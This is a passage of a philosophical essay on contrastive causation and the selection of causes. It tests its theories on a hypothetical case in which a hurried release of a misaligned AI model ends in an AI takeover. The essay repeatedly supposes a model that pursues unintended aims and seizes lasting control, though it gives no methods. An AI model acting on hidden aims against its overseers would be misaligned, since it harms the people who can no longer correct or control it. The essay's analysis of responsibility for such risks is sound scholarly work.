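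That does not explain why a denial can sound true. If every student passed a test, "Some students passed" is misleading, but nobody would correct it by saying "No student passed". Montminy and Russo therefore appeal instead to what the philosopher Kent Bach calls expansion, in which listeners fill out a sentence before judging it. When Roger has scraped his knee, "Roger is not going to die" is literally false, since he is mortal. But everyone understands it to mean that he is not going to die from the scrape, so they agree.

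Montminy and Russo use expansion to explain stress, but it can also explain the sentence about misalignment. People who have been discussing staged releases could expand "Misalignment did not cause the takeover" to "Misalignment is not why there was a takeover rather than a fault found in testing." The longer sentence is true, which would explain why the shorter one sounds acceptable even if it is literally false. One weakness of this explanation is that it is very flexible. Schaffer considers letting listeners add contrasts this way and worries that, without constraints, they could add almost anything.

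Montminy and Russo have a simpler explanation of the forest fire case. The rangers already know that fires need oxygen, so mentioning oxygen is irrelevant and uninformative, and people often hear "caused" as "was the cause of". The rangers would probably not object to "The oxygen was *a* cause of the fire", though they would see no point in saying it.

In the takeover case, the same rewording provides evidence from ordinary speech that favours the invariantist over the contextualist. "Misalignment was not a cause of the takeover" sounds false to anyone who accepts the facts of the base case, even while they are comparing the takeover with a staged release. If the original denial were true in that conversation, this version should be true too. A contextualist could reply that the words "a cause" prompt people to consider more alternatives.

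How we describe an event can have a similar effect to stress. In an example from Ernest Sosa, a loud gunshot kills someone. "The loud noise killed the victim" is true if the noise and the shot are the same event. It sounds odd because the speaker seems to assume that the loudness mattered, when a silenced shot would also have killed the victim.

On Montminy and Russo's view, "the hurried release caused the takeover" and "the release of a misaligned model caused the takeover" are likewise both true, and they name the same event as the cause. Each speaker assumes that the feature they mention mattered, and in the base case both are right. If the release happened on a Tuesday, "the Tuesday release caused the takeover" is also true, even though the day made no difference.

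### Two assassins and a change of facts

Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) describes two assassins, Captain and Assistant, who have come to kill Victim. Captain sees Victim and yells "Fire!", and Assistant shoots. Victim hears the order, ducks and survives. Did Captain's order cause Victim to survive?

Hitchcock put the case to many colleagues. A lot of them had no clear opinion, and the rest were evenly divided. Some changed their minds when they heard the details in a different order. If Captain had said nothing, Assistant would not have fired and Victim would have survived. But the order made Victim duck, and without ducking Victim would have died.

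Northcott tried to sharpen people's judgements by filling in the story in two ways:

- In a crowded marketplace, the crowd is about to carry Victim out of range. The assassins have lost sight of each other, so Captain has to yell to have any chance of success. Victim would have escaped without the yell, and Northcott judges that it did not cause the survival.
- On a balcony, the assassins have plenty of time, and Captain is about to give a silent signal to shoot. Captain yells on impulse instead, and Victim ducks. Without the yell there would have been a silent signal and a shot, and Northcott judges that the yell did cause the survival.

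Montminy and Russo accept both verdicts but deny that the verdicts support contextualism. They argue that Northcott's two cases differ in what would have happened without the yell, which is a fact about the assassins, not the people discussing them. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen made the same objection in 2012. Any invariantist can agree that a sentence is true of one situation and false of another. A fair test would keep the situation the same and change only the conversation.

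Montminy and Russo raise a similar complaint about Schaffer's railway switch. Schaffer imagines one group of speakers who expect a derailment and another who expect a safe arrival. They argue that either the switch was in a different position in each case or one group has misunderstood the situation. If everyone knows that the switch was set to "broken" and that someone then moved it to "local", they find it hard to see how anyone could deny that moving it caused the safe arrival.

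The complaint also affects an argument about causal chains. A terrorist is about to set off a bomb with his right forefinger when a dog bites it off, so he uses his left. The bite caused him to use his left forefinger, and his using it caused the explosion, but the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. Schaffer's explanation is that we first compare using the left forefinger with using the right, and then with walking away. He argues that the chain holds if we compare using the left forefinger with the same alternative in both steps.

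As an example of a chain that holds, Schaffer supposes that the dog was meant to bite off the terrorist's head. Montminy and Russo object that he has again added a fact, because a dog that might well have killed the terrorist is a different threat from one that could only bite off a finger.

Even so, Schaffer's rule is a useful check on the claim that the race caused the takeover. In the base case, competition caused a hurried release rather than a staged one, and a hurried release rather than a staged one caused the takeover, so competition was a cause of the takeover. Competition would not have been a cause if it had only moved the release from Wednesday to Tuesday, even though the release, compared with no release at all, would still have caused the takeover.

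The complaint about changed facts does not apply to the sentence about misalignment. Two people can agree on every row of the base case's table, and so on what would have happened under each kind of release, and still have different foils in mind. Any difference in what they are willing to say then comes from the conversation. It remains open whether that difference is one of truth or only of aptness.

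Hitchcock also uses the assassins example to argue that once we know what would have happened in each case, there may be nothing left to disagree about. A further verdict on whether the order "really" caused the survival would not help us understand the survival, decide what to do, or judge whether to praise Captain. He argues that there are several causal relations, each useful for some purpose, and that philosophers are wrong to look for a single one.

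In his example, birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself carries a risk of clots. For some women, the pills lower the overall risk. A woman deciding whether to take them needs to know the overall effect, while a company trying to make a safer pill needs to know about the harmful effect. Competition between AI companies could be similar if it hurried releases but also gave companies a reason to look for faults in one another's models. There would then be two good answers to whether competition caused the danger, one about its overall effect and one about the effect of hurried releases.

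### What people say when the contrast changes

In experiments, changing the implied contrast changed the causes people gave. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, describes a set of these experiments that the psychologist Ann McGill published in 1989. Cheng and Novick (1991) list McGill's theory among the theories in which people explain an event by comparing it with a contrasting background.

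McGill began with a well-known difference between explaining one's own choices and explaining someone else's. Students asked why they chose chemistry tend to mention something about chemistry, but when asked why their roommate chose it, they tend to mention something about the roommate. Psychologists had treated this as a bias. McGill suspected that students took the first question to mean why they chose chemistry rather than another subject, and the second to mean why their roommate, rather than someone else, chose it.

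McGill tested this by making the focus of the question explicit, for example by asking "Why did *you in particular* choose chemistry?" Hilton reports that this greatly reduced the difference between the two kinds of explanation. McGill also tested a similar account of why people credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances.

These results are good evidence that people respond to contrasts, and they suggest that people asked about a staged release would mention the race more often. But contextualists and invariantists would both predict these results. A student who says "I've always liked laboratories" has answered the question without denying that the subject's good job prospects were also a cause. To test contextualism, an experimenter would have to ask people whether the factor they left out was a cause at all.

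Hilton's own work comes closer to this by separating truth from relevance. In one story, a watch breaks when a hammer hits it, and the obvious explanation is the blow. When people learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they considered this explanation less informative, less relevant and less good, but no less true. In a comparison story, a factory worker with lung cancer blamed the factory. When people learned that the worker smoked heavily and had a family history of the disease, they considered that explanation less true as well.

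The measure can therefore detect doubts about truth, and people showed none in the case of the watch, as an invariantist would expect. If the takeover is like the watch, people comparing it with a staged release should consider misalignment a less relevant explanation but an equally true one. However, Schaffer relies on denials such as "The hammer did not cause the watch to break", and Hilton did not ask people to judge these.

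Other experiments favour one side less clearly. Bebb and Beebee describe a 2015 study by Clarke and colleagues about a collision between a driver who ran a red light and another driver, Greta, who had done nothing wrong. The researchers asked whether each driver was "one of the causes", and told some participants beforehand that the collision had many causes. Participants still gave the rule-breaker higher ratings, and only 38 percent agreed even slightly that Greta was a cause.

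In a study by Wesley Buckwalter, by contrast, a computer deleted some emails because two people were logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could choose one person's logging on, the other's, or both as the cause, more than 90 percent chose both. People seem much more willing to name several causes when the experimenter offers that answer.

Both studies varied who had broken a rule but didn't vary the foil, so they are only indirect evidence about contrasts. Bebb and Beebee note that a contrast can't explain the story of the receptionist's pens either, since the obvious alternative for both the professor and the assistant is not taking a pen.

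Better experiments might not settle the matter, because researchers who agree about how people pick out causes can still disagree about whether people are right to do so. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people judge causes by considering the more normal alternatives, and that this is a proper use of the concept of causation. Blanchard and Schaffer propose the same psychological process but call it a bias, and counting participants' answers would not show which view is correct.

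### The sentence under each view

The table shows what each view implies about the claim "Misalignment did not cause the takeover; the race did", given the facts of the base case.

| Foil in the conversation | Contextualism | Invariantism |
|---|---|---|
| A staged release of the same model, in which testers find the fault | True | False, but it points to what made the difference |
| An equally hurried release of an aligned model, with no takeover | False in both halves | False, and it points to the wrong factor |
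| No takeover | False, because both were causes | False, because both were causes |

The two views disagree only about one row, and only about whether its sentence is literally true. Both can accept the longer claim that competitive pressure, rather than its absence, caused a takeover rather than the testers finding the fault in time. Both can also accept that misalignment, rather than alignment, caused a takeover rather than a harmless launch, but did not cause a takeover rather than the testers finding the fault in time.

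As Bebb and Beebee point out, a causal claim with all its contrasts spelled out is true or false regardless of context. In their poisoning case, using 25 mg of poison rather than none caused the victim to die rather than survive, but using 25 mg rather than 20 mg did not. Anyone can check such claims by working out what would have happened under each alternative, without first deciding between contextualism and invariantism.

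The short version is risky on either view because people repeat it without its foil. If a newspaper reported that an expert said misalignment did not cause the takeover, readers might conclude that an aligned model would have been just as dangerous. That conclusion is false in the base case, and neither contextualists nor invariantists would defend it.

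## Rules for deciding which contrast should count

Spelling out both contrasts makes a causal claim precise but doesn't show that the speaker chose the right ones. In the base case, a person who already distrusts the company's managers can compare the takeover with a staged release, a person who distrusts its engineers can compare it with the release of an aligned model, and each will get the answer they expected.

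We can choose between the comparisons in at least four ways. We could leave the choice to whoever is asking, or prefer the alternative that is most normal, most useful to think about, or most like what actually happened. Mill's worry about circularity applies to all of them. If we compare the takeover with a staged release because we already believe the company should have waited, the answer can't support that belief.

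### Leaving the choice to the person asking

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, pointed out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question. If we want to know why some people catch influenza and others do not, the virus is part of the answer. But if we want to know why only some of the people who encounter the virus fall ill, the virus can't be the answer, because all of them encountered it.

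Mackie called the range of cases in which we look for a difference the causal field. The field for the first question is people in general, and the field for the second is people who have encountered the virus. Anything present in every case in a field can't be a cause relative to that field.

The cause of a single event also depends on the field. If we compare a man's skin cancer with his earlier good health, the cause may be a dose of radiation. But if we compare him with other men who stayed healthy after the same dose, the cause must be something else, perhaps an unknown feature of his constitution.

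A field is the case we want to explain and the cases we compare it with. If the field is every possible release of the misaligned model in the base case, hurry separates the releases that end in a takeover from those that do not, and competition explains the hurry. If the field is every hurried release, misalignment separates the two groups. If the field is all four releases in the original table, only the combination of hurry and misalignment does.

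Mackie thought it was "in general an arbitrary matter" whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, though we can't treat it as both at once. He did mention one constraint. If we say that a house caught fire partly because of a certain feature, we imply that it would still have been the same house without it. Likewise, if misalignment explains what this model did, an aligned version must count as the same model.

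Someone who thinks that a model's aims are part of its identity would reject this and put the misalignment in the field. But it would be strange if the cause of a takeover depended on what we call "the same model". An engineer could avoid the problem by asking about a different model the company might have trained for the same job.

Schaffer also lets the people in a conversation choose the contrast, as van Fraassen did with the question about Adam and the apple. Some philosophers would add a default to every causal claim, meaning how the things involved normally behave. Schaffer thinks contrasts make defaults unnecessary, so an alternative doesn't have to be normal to count, as long as the people talking have it in mind.

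This approach gives no contrast priority in the base case. Racing counts as the cause when the inquiry is about the company's release schedule, and misalignment does when it is about the company's training methods, so changing the question can reverse the result without any change in the facts.

This isn't circular, because choosing the question doesn't guarantee the answer, as the example of the overconfident managers showed. But the approach gives us no reason to prefer one question to the other, and that can mislead people.

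Suppose a government asks investigators to find out why the company released its model so quickly. They could dismiss evidence about training as irrelevant, just as Mackie allows someone studying influenza in humans to dismiss evidence about rats. They would then name competition as the cause. Newspaper readers might assume the investigators had weighed competition against misalignment and found it more important, when they had never compared the two.

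### Comparing what happened with what is normal

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that people do not treat all alternatives equally. They imagine a journal reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. Its authors will immediately think that a more ordinary reviewer might have accepted it, but they won't spend much time wondering what would have happened if they had written it with almost no "and"s.

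According to Hitchcock and Knobe, when something abnormal happens, people consider what would have happened if something more normal had taken its place. They are much less likely to imagine something abnormal in place of something normal. An event can be abnormal because it is rare, because it breaks a moral rule or an institution's policy, or because a machine or an organ isn't working properly. Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these standards into a single judgement of how normal the event is.

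The experiment with the receptionist's pens supports this account. Each student rated one statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for "The administrative assistant caused the problem", a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .001).

Professors and assistants both typically took pens, so the students can't have rated the professor higher because his action was rarer. Only the professor broke a rule. Each student rated just one of the two people, so the students weren't choosing between them.

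Perhaps the students were really saying whom they blamed. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote two stories in which something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the result. They gave the stories to 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers.

In one story, a hospital patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign a form. The pharmacist signs after checking the stock. The doctor also signs, although hospital policy forbids using the drug for the patient's condition. The patient recovers with no ill effects. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch its battery at once, though only the black one is supposed to.

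| Story | Factor that violated a norm | Average rating as a cause | Other factor | Average rating as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Doctor's decision | 3.9 | Pharmacist's decision | 2.5 |
| Machine | Red wire | 4.9 | Black wire | 2.7 |

No one can be to blame for a recovery, and no one would blame a wire, so blame for the outcome doesn't explain these results. The evidence from the drug story is weaker than it looks, though. The doctor's average rating was slightly below the middle of the scale, so people on average slightly disagreed that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and they disagreed more about the pharmacist. The philosophers followed the same pattern with higher ratings, giving 5.3 to the factor that violated a norm and 3.5 to the other in both stories.

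Both factors in the base case are abnormal. A company that skips its safety tests is behaving irresponsibly, and a model that pursues unintended aims isn't working properly. The result depends on which is more abnormal. If the law requires careful testing and almost every company does it, while hidden misalignment is common in new models, people will tend to imagine the company doing its tests, and so pick the hurry as the cause. If every company skips its tests and nearly all models turn out to be aligned, people will tend to imagine an aligned model instead, and so pick the misalignment.

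Even when people use norms to single out the hurry as a cause, they may not single out competition. Competing with other companies doesn't usually break any rule, and many governments encourage it. The managers' decision to skip the tests stands out more, so people may say that the managers caused the takeover and treat the rivals as part of the background. If the companies had all promised not to race and the rivals had broken the agreement, the competition itself would be abnormal.

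Montminy and Russo use norms to decide which alternatives are relevant, but not to narrow them down to one. They hold that support from any one norm is enough to make an alternative relevant, and that these norms reflect general human interests, not the interests of the people in a particular conversation. If a gardener agrees to water some flowers but watches television instead, his failure to water them is a cause of their wilting. The Queen of England also failed to water them, but she had no reason to, so her failure is not a cause.

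A reason can count even when a stronger one outweighs it. Montminy and Russo imagine someone who leaves home to look after a sick mother, while the flowers wilt. Leaving was the right decision, but not watering the flowers was still a cause of the wilting. By the same standard, even if the managers had a good reason to fear their rivals, they also had a reason to test the model, so their failure to test it was a cause of the takeover. A bakery across the street didn't test the model either, but that doesn't count as a cause because the bakery had no reason to test it.

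The company also had reasons to align the model, so both of our main alternatives are relevant, and this version of the rule doesn't select one factor over the other. Different norms wouldn't change that, because Montminy and Russo always count the complete absence of a factor as a relevant alternative.

Choosing the most normal alternative is partly circular, because the choice can depend on what we already think people ought to do. In one experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe mention, opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgements about acts intended to end the life of a fetus. Two people who disagree about whether the company ought to have waited may likewise name different causes of the takeover, and neither can prove the other wrong by pointing to the alternative they consider most normal.

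But breaking a norm counts as a cause only if it made a difference to the outcome. If the tests would have missed the fault and the restrictions would have failed, skipping them was just as irresponsible but did not cause the takeover. So someone who says the hurry caused the takeover is making a factual claim as well as judging the company.

### The rarer factor and the more common one

Hitchcock and Knobe defend selecting abnormal factors as causes because these are often the best things to change. For example, if one strange reviewer objects to the word "and", it would be foolish to stop using it, since the next reviewer won't care. *What Explains Causal Selection?* (Woodward 2025) examines this idea and a rival explanation of how people select causes.

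The experiments that Woodward discusses produced two main findings:

- When an effect needs two factors together, people tend to select the less normal one. If lightning strikes dry leaves and starts a fire, they name the lightning, because dry leaves are common and lightning is rare. Psychologists call this a conjunctive case.
- When either factor alone would be enough, people tend to select the more normal one. This is a disjunctive case.

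Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard found both patterns in animations of moving balls, in which nobody broke a rule. In the conjunctive version, a third ball went through a gate only if two others both got past barriers and hit it. When this happened, viewers overwhelmingly said the third ball went through because of the ball that the barriers usually stopped. When one ball would have been enough and both got past the barriers, viewers chose the ball that usually did.

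The base case is conjunctive, because a takeover needs both the hurry and the misalignment. We would therefore expect people to select whichever is rarer. A measure that Icard and other colleagues proposed in 2017 gives the same prediction. It combines how necessary a factor is for the effect with how sufficient it is:

strength of C = P(¬C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency

Here P(C) is how often the factor C occurs. Necessity is the probability that the effect would disappear if we removed C, and sufficiency is the probability that the effect would follow if we added C where it was missing. The measure weights necessity more when C is rare and sufficiency more when C is common.

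Let h be the proportion of releases that are hurried and m the proportion of models that are misaligned, and suppose the two are independent. In the base case, removing the hurry is certain to prevent the takeover, so its necessity is 1. Adding a hurry leads to a takeover only if the model is misaligned, so its sufficiency is m. Therefore

strength of the hurry = (1 − h) + hm

strength of the misalignment = (1 − m) + mh

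Subtracting the second line from the first gives m − h, so whichever is rarer, hurried releases or misaligned models, is the stronger cause. For example, if 80 percent of releases are hurried and 10 percent of models are misaligned, the hurry scores 0.28 and the misalignment scores 0.98.

But we still have to decide which releases to count. Hurried releases might be common among the few companies building the most powerful models and rare in the software industry as a whole. Someone who counts only the leading AI companies could then select the misalignment as the cause, while someone who counts all software could select the hurry. Choosing a population therefore raises Mackie's problem of choosing a field again.

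In a disjunctive case, a factor's strength is how often it occurs. In the earlier example, competition and overconfidence would each have been enough to make the company hurry, so neither passed the but-for test. This measure still identifies competition as the cause if fierce competition is constant in the industry and overconfidence is rare.

Constant competition would also make rushed releases common, which would weaken the case for calling the rush the cause of the takeover. We could then say, without contradiction, that competition caused the rush and that misalignment, more than the rush, caused the takeover.

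Icard's measure wrongly predicts one of the results with the balls. In the conjunctive version, blocking either ball was enough to keep the third ball from going through the gate. When the barriers stopped both balls, the measure therefore predicts that people will select the one that the barriers usually stopped, but people chose each ball half the time.

Suppose another company aligned its model and released it in stages, and there was no takeover. If people judge this case as they judged the blocked balls, they will be equally willing to credit the alignment and the staged release, even if one was much rarer. So people may select the cause of a success differently from the cause of a disaster.

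### A regulator and a researcher

The other explanation Woodward considers is that people select the factor it would be best to act on. If we want to start a fire, and dry leaves are usually lying around already, we should bring a match. If we want to prevent one, it doesn't matter which we remove, because a fire needs both. Some psychologists argue that this still favours naming the match, since acting on it is better for starting a fire and no worse for preventing one.

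That argument doesn't work for a takeover, because we want only to prevent it rather than bring it about. Removing either the hurry or the misalignment would prevent it. If both changes are certain to work, rarity gives us no reason to prefer one over the other.

One change is usually easier to make than the other. Woodward notes that most versions of the explanation rely only on how common each factor is, but that how hard each is to change should matter too. For example, lightning and lit matches are both rare, but a match is much easier to control.

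Difficulty also depends on who is acting. A regulator may be able to stop a company from releasing an untested model without knowing how to train a better one, while a researcher may be able to improve the training but have no influence over the release date. They can agree about everything that happened and still be able to change different things.

In the earlier example with invented chances, the risk fell by 0.30 if the company slowed the release and by 0.35 if it aligned the model. The expected benefit of an attempt is the fall in risk multiplied by the attempt's chance of success.

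| Person | Chance of slowing the release | Expected fall in risk | Chance of aligning the model | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| Researcher | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The regulator should focus on the rush to release and the researcher on the misalignment. In general, slowing the release is the better choice if 0.30 times the chance of slowing it exceeds 0.35 times the chance of aligning the model. This means the chance of slowing the release must be more than seven-sixths the chance of aligning the model.

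Several facts could reverse these answers. If a rival would immediately release an equally dangerous model, slowing one company would barely reduce the risk, and the regulator might do better to pay for alignment research. If the researcher already knew how to align the model but needed another six months, it might be best to persuade the managers to wait.

Even if we decide that the hurry is what should change, it doesn't follow that we should reduce competition. A regulator could require every company to pass the same tests before releasing a model and let them compete as much as before. Reducing competition would be more useful if companies were likely to evade the tests when under enough pressure.

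Woodward also describes a case in which the more common factor is the better one to change. A malnourished person dies of an infection. The malnutrition would not have been fatal without an infection, but any of many infections would have been enough. Each particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so Icard's measure selects the infection, as a doctor filling in a death certificate probably would. A public health worker might select the malnutrition instead. The patient might well have died of another infection without this one, so strengthening the immune system would be better than preventing every infection separately.

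Woodward says malnutrition is the more robust cause, meaning that it can lead to death in a wide range of circumstances. He knew of no experiments on what people say about such cases, but he thinks there is a good argument for selecting malnutrition even if most people don't.

People who blame racing could argue that racing is like the malnutrition. If companies keep rushing out powerful models, one of them will eventually have a dangerous fault, and fixing that fault only means that the disaster will come from another model. People who blame misalignment could argue instead that as long as nobody knows how to align a powerful model, someone will eventually release a dangerous one without proper safeguards, whether because of competition, overconfidence or theft.

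Which argument is better depends on what would have happened next if the first takeover had been prevented. The base case doesn't settle this, because it includes only one dangerous model. To find out, we would need to know how often models are misaligned in ways that testing can catch, and how often companies skip their tests when they have no close rivals.

The usefulness rule is less circular than the rule about norms. Once we know who is acting and what they want to achieve, which change would work best is a factual question. But the answer depends on what each person can do, and people can be wrong or dishonest about that. A manager who insists that slowing down was impossible can use this rule to direct attention to the engineers. Before accepting that, we would need to check whether the manager could have slowed down.

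The most useful change to make is not always a good explanation of why something happened. After an arson attack, a building's owner might learn that sprinklers are the best protection against future fires, but few people would conclude that the missing sprinklers, rather than the arsonist, caused the fire.

This problem is especially serious for a takeover. By definition, AI systems would have gained lasting control, so people might have no chance to apply what they had learned. The usefulness rule makes more sense for people deciding how to prevent a takeover than for anyone explaining one after it has happened.

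### Choosing the smallest change

Lipton observed that people tend to choose foils whose histories are similar to what actually happened. We often ask a contrastive question because two situations looked alike and turned out differently. He was describing what people do, but we could turn this into a rule and compare the takeover with the safe outcome that would have required the smallest change.

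It isn't obvious whether a staged release or an aligned model is the smaller change, because there are several ways to measure the size of a change.

| Measure | Smaller change in the base case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many events would have been different before the takeover | Aligned model | The fault was hidden, so almost everything would have looked the same until the model acted on its aims |
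| How long history could have stayed the same | Staged release | The company trained the model before deciding how to release it |
| How easily the company could have made the change | Probably staged release | The managers could have decided to wait, but the engineers may not have known how to align the model |

The facts could change any of these answers. If a mistake in the last week of training caused the misalignment, the system could have been aligned without any change to history until shortly before the release, and the mistake might have been easy to avoid. If the company had signed contracts a year earlier that fixed the release date, a staged release would have required an earlier change.

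Selecting racing as the cause raises a further difficulty. A staged release could have happened because there was less competition, or because the managers resisted the same competition. Removing the competition would mean changing several other companies, perhaps over many years, which is a much larger change than changing the managers' minds. Under Lewis's rule about keeping the past fixed, we would also leave the rivals in place and change only the managers' decision.

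If we do that, the competitive pressure is present in both histories, so by Lipton's difference condition it no longer explains why the company hurried. We should name the managers' decision as the cause instead, as with the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. Someone who wants to blame racing could reply that the pressure determined the managers' decision in the base case, so we can't change the decision without changing the pressure. This is reasonable, but the staged release then requires a much larger change than it first seemed to, so the rule will probably favour the aligned model.

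If we take closeness literally, we may select neither racing nor misalignment as the cause. Suppose a brief power failure would have shut the model down just as it began to act. That is a much smaller change than a different release plan or a different model, so the closest safe outcome would be one in which the power failed, and the cause of the takeover would be that the electricity stayed on. Most people would instead call such a power failure a lucky escape.

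An experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Hitchcock and Knobe describe, suggests why people ignore such possibilities. Participants read about a teenager on drugs who drives a truck through a red light and kills Mr Jones, on his way home from work. In one version, Mr Jones left work early but took his usual route. In the other, he left at the usual time but took a scenic route.

Kahneman and Tversky told both groups that Mr Jones sometimes did each of these things, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who read that he had left early tended to write that he should have left at his regular time, and people who read about the scenic route that he should have taken his regular one. In both versions, a small change to either the time or the route could have saved him, but people usually changed whichever was unusual. They seem to have cared more about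 what was normal than about the size of the change.

Lipton notes that when we ask about an abnormal event, the natural foil is often what normally happens. He leaves open why people choose one contrast over another, so he could accept that normality sometimes matters more than closeness.

Close comparisons between actual cases still help us discover causes, as the famine example showed. But they don't show that the factor we discover is more important than the ones we held fixed.

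The rule isn't circular if we measure closeness by counting differences between actual cases, but it is if "close" means that something could easily have happened. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will see an aligned model as a small change, and someone who thinks companies can easily resist competition will say the same of a staged release. They would have to settle their disagreement about what could have been done before either could use closeness to choose a cause.

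## From the selected cause to blame

People can agree about what caused something without blaming anyone for it, as with the red wire in Hitchcock and Knobe's story. An agent is to blame for the takeover only if the agent helped to bring it about and failed to meet a duty despite having enough knowledge and control to meet it.

We can also use the duty to choose a contrast, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done what the duty required.

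### The people behind each cause

Selecting competitive pressure as the cause can spread the blame widely, because the pressure is not an agent and results from what many people do. They include rivals who develop their own models, investors who reward whoever releases first and governments that encourage the contest. This choice of cause can also partly excuse the company, which then looks like one more party reacting to the others.

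But someone can add to the pressure without deserving blame. The rivals in the base case helped to cause the hurry by being close behind, but they may have done nothing wrong. The same is true of an investor who only bought shares, though not of one who threatened to replace the managers unless they skipped the tests.

Governments are harder to judge because their fault, if any, was a failure to act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains, English and American courts don't usually hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, even if acting would have prevented it. The exceptions include people who created the danger or had undertaken to deal with it. A government that had promised to test every powerful model and then did not would therefore be easier to blame than one that had made no promise.

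If a rival had breached a duty, perhaps by breaking an agreement not to race, it might still argue that the company's own decision came between the breach and the takeover. Courts sometimes accept this argument when the later person acted voluntarily and with serious fault, as managers who knowingly skipped their tests might have done. However, the later person must also have acted independently of any motive the earlier one supplied, and here the rival helped supply the motive.

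If we select misalignment as the cause, we blame a smaller group, the people who trained the model and those who should have checked it. They may work for the same company as the managers who hurried the release. In that case, choosing between racing and misalignment may change which employees we blame, but the company is answerable for both.

Suppose one company trained the misaligned model and another released it without testing, and both contributions were necessary for the takeover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts commonly hold each wrongdoer in such cases liable for the whole harm. A court could therefore hold both companies liable without deciding which was "the" cause.

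### Comparing a breach with lawful conduct

Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach of duty. Schaffer (2010), in *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, argues that this question is implicitly contrastive. We have to imagine that the defendant acted lawfully, not just that the breach did not occur, because many things could have replaced the breach. We also have to compare the damage with a particular alternative in which the plaintiff was better off.

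Schaffer's more explicit version of the test is whether the plaintiff would have fared better if the defendant had acted lawfully. This fills both extra places in his account of causation, with lawful conduct as the alternative to the cause and the plaintiff's better outcome as the foil.

If the company in the base case had a duty to test its model, we compare skipping the tests with doing them, and the takeover with the outcome in which testers find the fault. Schaffer had trouble explaining how an ordinary conversation supplies both contrasts, one for the cause and one for the effect. In court, the duty and the plaintiff's complaint can supply them.

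There is often more than one way to act lawfully, though. In an English case, *The Empire Jamaica*, shipowners breached a duty by hiring an unlicensed pilot, who fell asleep and crashed the ship. The court held that the breach did not cause the crash, since the pilot was generally competent and a licence would not have kept him awake. Schaffer gets this result by comparing the voyage with one under a licensed pilot. But the owners could also have acted lawfully by keeping the ship in port, and then there would have been no crash.

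### Doing no more than the duty requires

In *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, Broadbent (2009) proposes a rule for choosing between lawful alternatives. The breach must be a difference between the actual case and a "legally appropriate foil" in which the claimant did not suffer the harm. A foil is legally appropriate only if it requires the defendant to meet the duty, but not in any particular way.

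The shipowners could have met their duty by hiring a licensed pilot, who might have fallen asleep too. Keeping the ship in port would have been more than their duty required, so it isn't an appropriate foil, and their breach was not a cause of the crash.

In Broadbent's own example, Jane walks home very drunk in a country where being very drunk on the pavement breaches a duty to other road users. Richard's car swerves off the road and hits her, injuring Jane and damaging the car. Both breaches pass the but-for test, since there would have been no collision if Jane had stayed off the street. But only Richard's breach was a cause. Jane could have met her duty by being sober in the same place, and the car would still have hit her, whereas Richard could have met his by not swerving, which would have prevented the collision.

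To avoid silly counterexamples, Broadbent also excludes gratuitous changes to the facts. For instance, Richard's lawyer can't argue that Richard might have met his duty by having a stroke five seconds earlier.

Broadbent's account is closer to Lipton's than to Schaffer's. Broadbent uses a single foil, a whole scenario without the harm, and asks whether the breach is a difference between that scenario and what happened. Schaffer gives the breach and the damage separate alternatives. Schaffer suggested that the law codifies the right contrasts, but Broadbent replies that it does not do so explicitly, so courts need a rule for finding them.

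Broadbent treats the choice of foil as a question of law and whether the breach made the difference as a question of fact. Passing the test does not prove that the breach was the cause, because the two scenarios also differ in other ways. Richard's swerve, for example, also heated his tyres. Broadbent suggests that once a claimant has passed the test, courts should presume causation and let the defendant argue against it.

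The rule resembles Northcott's condition on mixed alternatives. The breach fails the test if an ordinary way of meeting the duty would still have led to the harm, even if other ways would have prevented it.

### Three duties in the base case

The company might have had a duty to test its model, to release only aligned models, or not to build such a system at all, and each duty leads to a different contrast.

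| Duty | Contrast | Selected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model before adequate tests | The same misaligned model, released only after testing | The untested release |
| Not to release a misaligned model | An aligned model, released just as quickly | The model's misalignment |
| Not to build such a system | No such system | The decision to build it |

The duty to test does not require the model to have particular aims, so we keep the misalignment and imagine that the company tested the model. In the base case, the tests expose the misalignment and there is no takeover, so the breach was a cause. But we have selected the company's failure to test rather than the competition, which explains why the company breached its duty but is not itself a breach.

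If this duty required only testing, the company could have run adequate tests, found the fault and released the model anyway. It would have met its duty, and the takeover would still have happened. A company under enough pressure might well release a model it knew was faulty, so the possibility is hard to dismiss as gratuitous. For the breach to be a clear cause of the takeover, the duty would have to forbid releasing the model until it had passed its tests.

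Tests can also miss faults. In the earlier invented figures, the chance of a takeover is 0.40 after a hurried release and 0.10 after a staged one. If 100 companies hurry and 40 takeovers follow, 10 of which would have happened even with staged releases, then testing would have prevented the other 30, or 75 percent. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so a court using these figures could find that the breach caused the takeover. If the risk after a staged release were between 0.20 and 0.40, hurrying would still raise the risk, but the claim would fail because testing would have prevented fewer than half of the takeovers.

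The duty to release only aligned models doesn't limit how fast a company releases them. The company could have met it by rushing out an aligned model, so the rush is the same on both sides of the contrast and misalignment makes the difference. But this assumes that the company could have aligned the model. If nobody knew how, it could have met the duty only by not releasing the model, and the contrast is then between releasing the model and withholding it.

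Broadbent points out that English law sometimes imposes duties that people are unable to meet, as it does on learner drivers. So a company could have a duty that it can't meet while staying in business, even though this may seem unfair. A company that can't make its model safe can also wait, which a learner already on the road can't do.

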